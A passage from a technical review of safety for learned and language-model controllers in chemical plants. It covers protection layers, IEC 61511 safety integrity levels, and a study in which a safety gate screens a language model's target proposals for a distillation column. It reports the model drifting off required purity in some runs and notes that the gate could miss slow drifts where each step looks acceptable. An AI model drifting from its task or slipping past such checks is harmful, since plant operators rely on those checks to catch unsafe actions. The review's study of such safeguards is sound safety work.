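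Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address this gap by calculating an upper confidence bound on each new policy's cost in the real system before the policy goes into use. The aim is for every policy in an unlimited series of updates to be safe with high probability, however inaccurate the simulator is. They tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators. The constraint is still the CMDP's limit on average cost, so it allows occasional serious violations.

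### Layers of protection

Chemical plants do not depend on the controller alone to prevent accidents. Suppose the pressure starts to rise in a reactor like the one in the Tennessee Eastman process, which has a normal limit of 2,895 kPa and a shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa. Several layers of protection can stop it:

1. **Basic control.** The controller opens a vent or increases the cooling to keep the pressure below 2,895 kPa. A learned policy would normally work here.
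2. **Alarm.** If the pressure passes the normal limit, an alarm alerts the operators.
3. **Operator action.** An operator finds the cause and intervenes, for example by cutting the feed. The alarm and the operator count as one layer, because neither is any use without the other.
4. **Safety system.** At 3,000 kPa, a separate system trips the plant, which means that it closes the feed valves and shuts the reactor down, whatever the controller is doing.

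If all of this fails, a relief valve can still release the gas before the vessel bursts.

The layers protect the plant only if they fail independently. A safety system therefore normally has its own pressure sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve. If the controller and the safety system shared a sensor that stuck at 2,800 kPa, the policy would keep raising the pressure and the safety system would never trip.

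The rule-based fallback in Darmstadt, the return to the usual rules in Luo and colleagues' buildings, and action repair all belong to basic control. All three are useful, but they may share sensors, software or a network connection with the policy. In Yokkaichi, the separate emergency shutdown system was the more important safeguard. It would have worked the same way whether a policy, an operator or a conventional controller was controlling the valves.

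### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, grades each protective function by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. A protective function is one complete action, such as "close the feed valve if the pressure reaches 3,000 kPa", and includes the sensor, the logic unit and the valve. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL):

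| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous events that get through |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | Up to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Up to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of the parts and the time between tests. Suppose a function develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year and repair any fault they find. A fault that occurs at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average, so the function is out of order 0.5% of the time. It therefore fails in about one in 200 emergencies, which is within SIL 2.

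These levels do not apply to an ordinary controller. A protective function acts only in an emergency, so engineers can measure it by the share of emergencies it would miss. An ordinary controller runs all the time and its errors can cause emergencies, so the useful measure is how often it causes one.

The calculation doesn't suit a neural network either. A valve fails at random as it ages, and testing and repair restore it. A trained policy doesn't age, but it repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic fault. Component failure rates don't describe such faults, so the standard deals with them through rules for design, review and testing.

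A better controller still makes the plant safer. Suppose basic control lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, operators fail to respond to one alarm in ten, and the safety function above fails one time in 200. The pressure then gets past all three layers about once in 20,000 years. If a learned policy lets the pressure rise dangerously once a year instead, this happens about once in 2,000 years with the same safety system. To restore the original rate, engineers would need a safety function that fails only one time in 2,000, which is SIL 3.

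If emergencies occur more than once a year, the table no longer applies, and the standard grades the function by its dangerous failures per hour. A policy that earns more by running close to the shutdown limit could alone push emergencies above that rate. A count of simulated trips would therefore be more useful to a plant's engineers than a cost summed over an episode.

The standard also does not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Showing from operating experience alone that a policy meets even this rate would take about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure, and the year in Yokkaichi was about 3% of that.

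### Learned supervisors above conventional controllers

Another way to limit the damage a policy can do is to let the existing controllers operate the valves and have the policy change only the controllers' targets. Some such protection has to come from outside the policy. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees of stability or safety for model-free reinforcement learning, the family that includes PPO, SAC and the other algorithms in the benchmark results above. Two studies from 2026 tested learned policies that set targets in this way, both only in simulation.

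Torraca Neto and colleagues simulated the gas compressors on an offshore platform. Their PPO policy made small changes to four pressure targets and one flow target. The conventional controllers and the protection against surge (a damaging reversal of flow in a compressor) worked as before. When the gas flow suddenly increased, the total tracking error was 54% lower with the policy than with fixed targets, and within about 5% of the error with an MPC controller.

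But the policy also overheated the compressors more than either alternative. It had 80 to 90% more temperature violations than MPC, and their total size was about 40% greater. The lower-level conventional controllers could not prevent this because they were following the policy's targets. Torraca Neto and colleagues attribute the violations to the use of penalties in the reward and recommend adding hard limits before any practical application.

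The test may also have been outside the policy's training conditions. Training episodes lasted 300 simulated seconds, but in the test the flow increased at 400 seconds. Time was one of the policy's inputs, and as described, its training never included values that high. The results come from one trained policy and one main disturbance, so they are better evidence that a supervisor can cause violations than of how many to expect.

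Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, used a language model as the supervisor of a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the model proposed purity targets for the two products, and an MPC controller adjusted the column to reach them. A safety gate checked each proposal first:

1. It copied the current state of the simulated column.
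2. It ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed stayed as it was.
3. It checked the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve ranges.
4. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal, kept the last accepted targets and recorded the reason.

With the language model, the accumulated error was at most 36% of that with MPC alone when the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating conditions, but about ten times as large when the task was to hold the column steady against a disturbance. A second language model also did badly on disturbances, and its results did not confirm the advantage on new targets. Rosenthal recommends MPC for routine control and a gated language model only where the plant needs new targets.

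In some runs, the language model stopped tracking the required purity and moved the column far from it. In the worst of these cases, the gate reduced the error from about 11.5 to 0.77. This was still about twice MPC's error, because the gate could block bad targets but not propose good ones. Adding one line to the model's instructions reduced the number of runs with this behaviour from six in ten to none in ten. This fix was simple, but it came after the fault had appeared, so it offers little protection against new faults.

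Of the gate's 590 interventions in the main test, 534 occurred because the required purity was exactly at a safety limit. If a product must be 99% pure and the gate blocks anything below 99%, even a tiny dip triggers it. But the gate also corrected 318 proposals that were actively harmful. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the targets, the limits and the gate together. Because the gate examines one proposal at a time, it can miss the start of a slow drift in which each step looks acceptable.

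The gate's copy used the same equations as the simulated column and started from its exact state, so an unexpected change in the feed was the main thing that could make a prediction wrong. In a real plant, the copy's equations would have errors, and it would start from imperfect sensor readings. The Darmstadt simulator underestimated the policy's temperature shortfall by a factor of almost four, and a gate with errors that large could approve targets that break a limit. Researchers could test this without a plant by giving the copy slightly wrong equations and noisy readings, then counting how many harmful proposals the gate approves.
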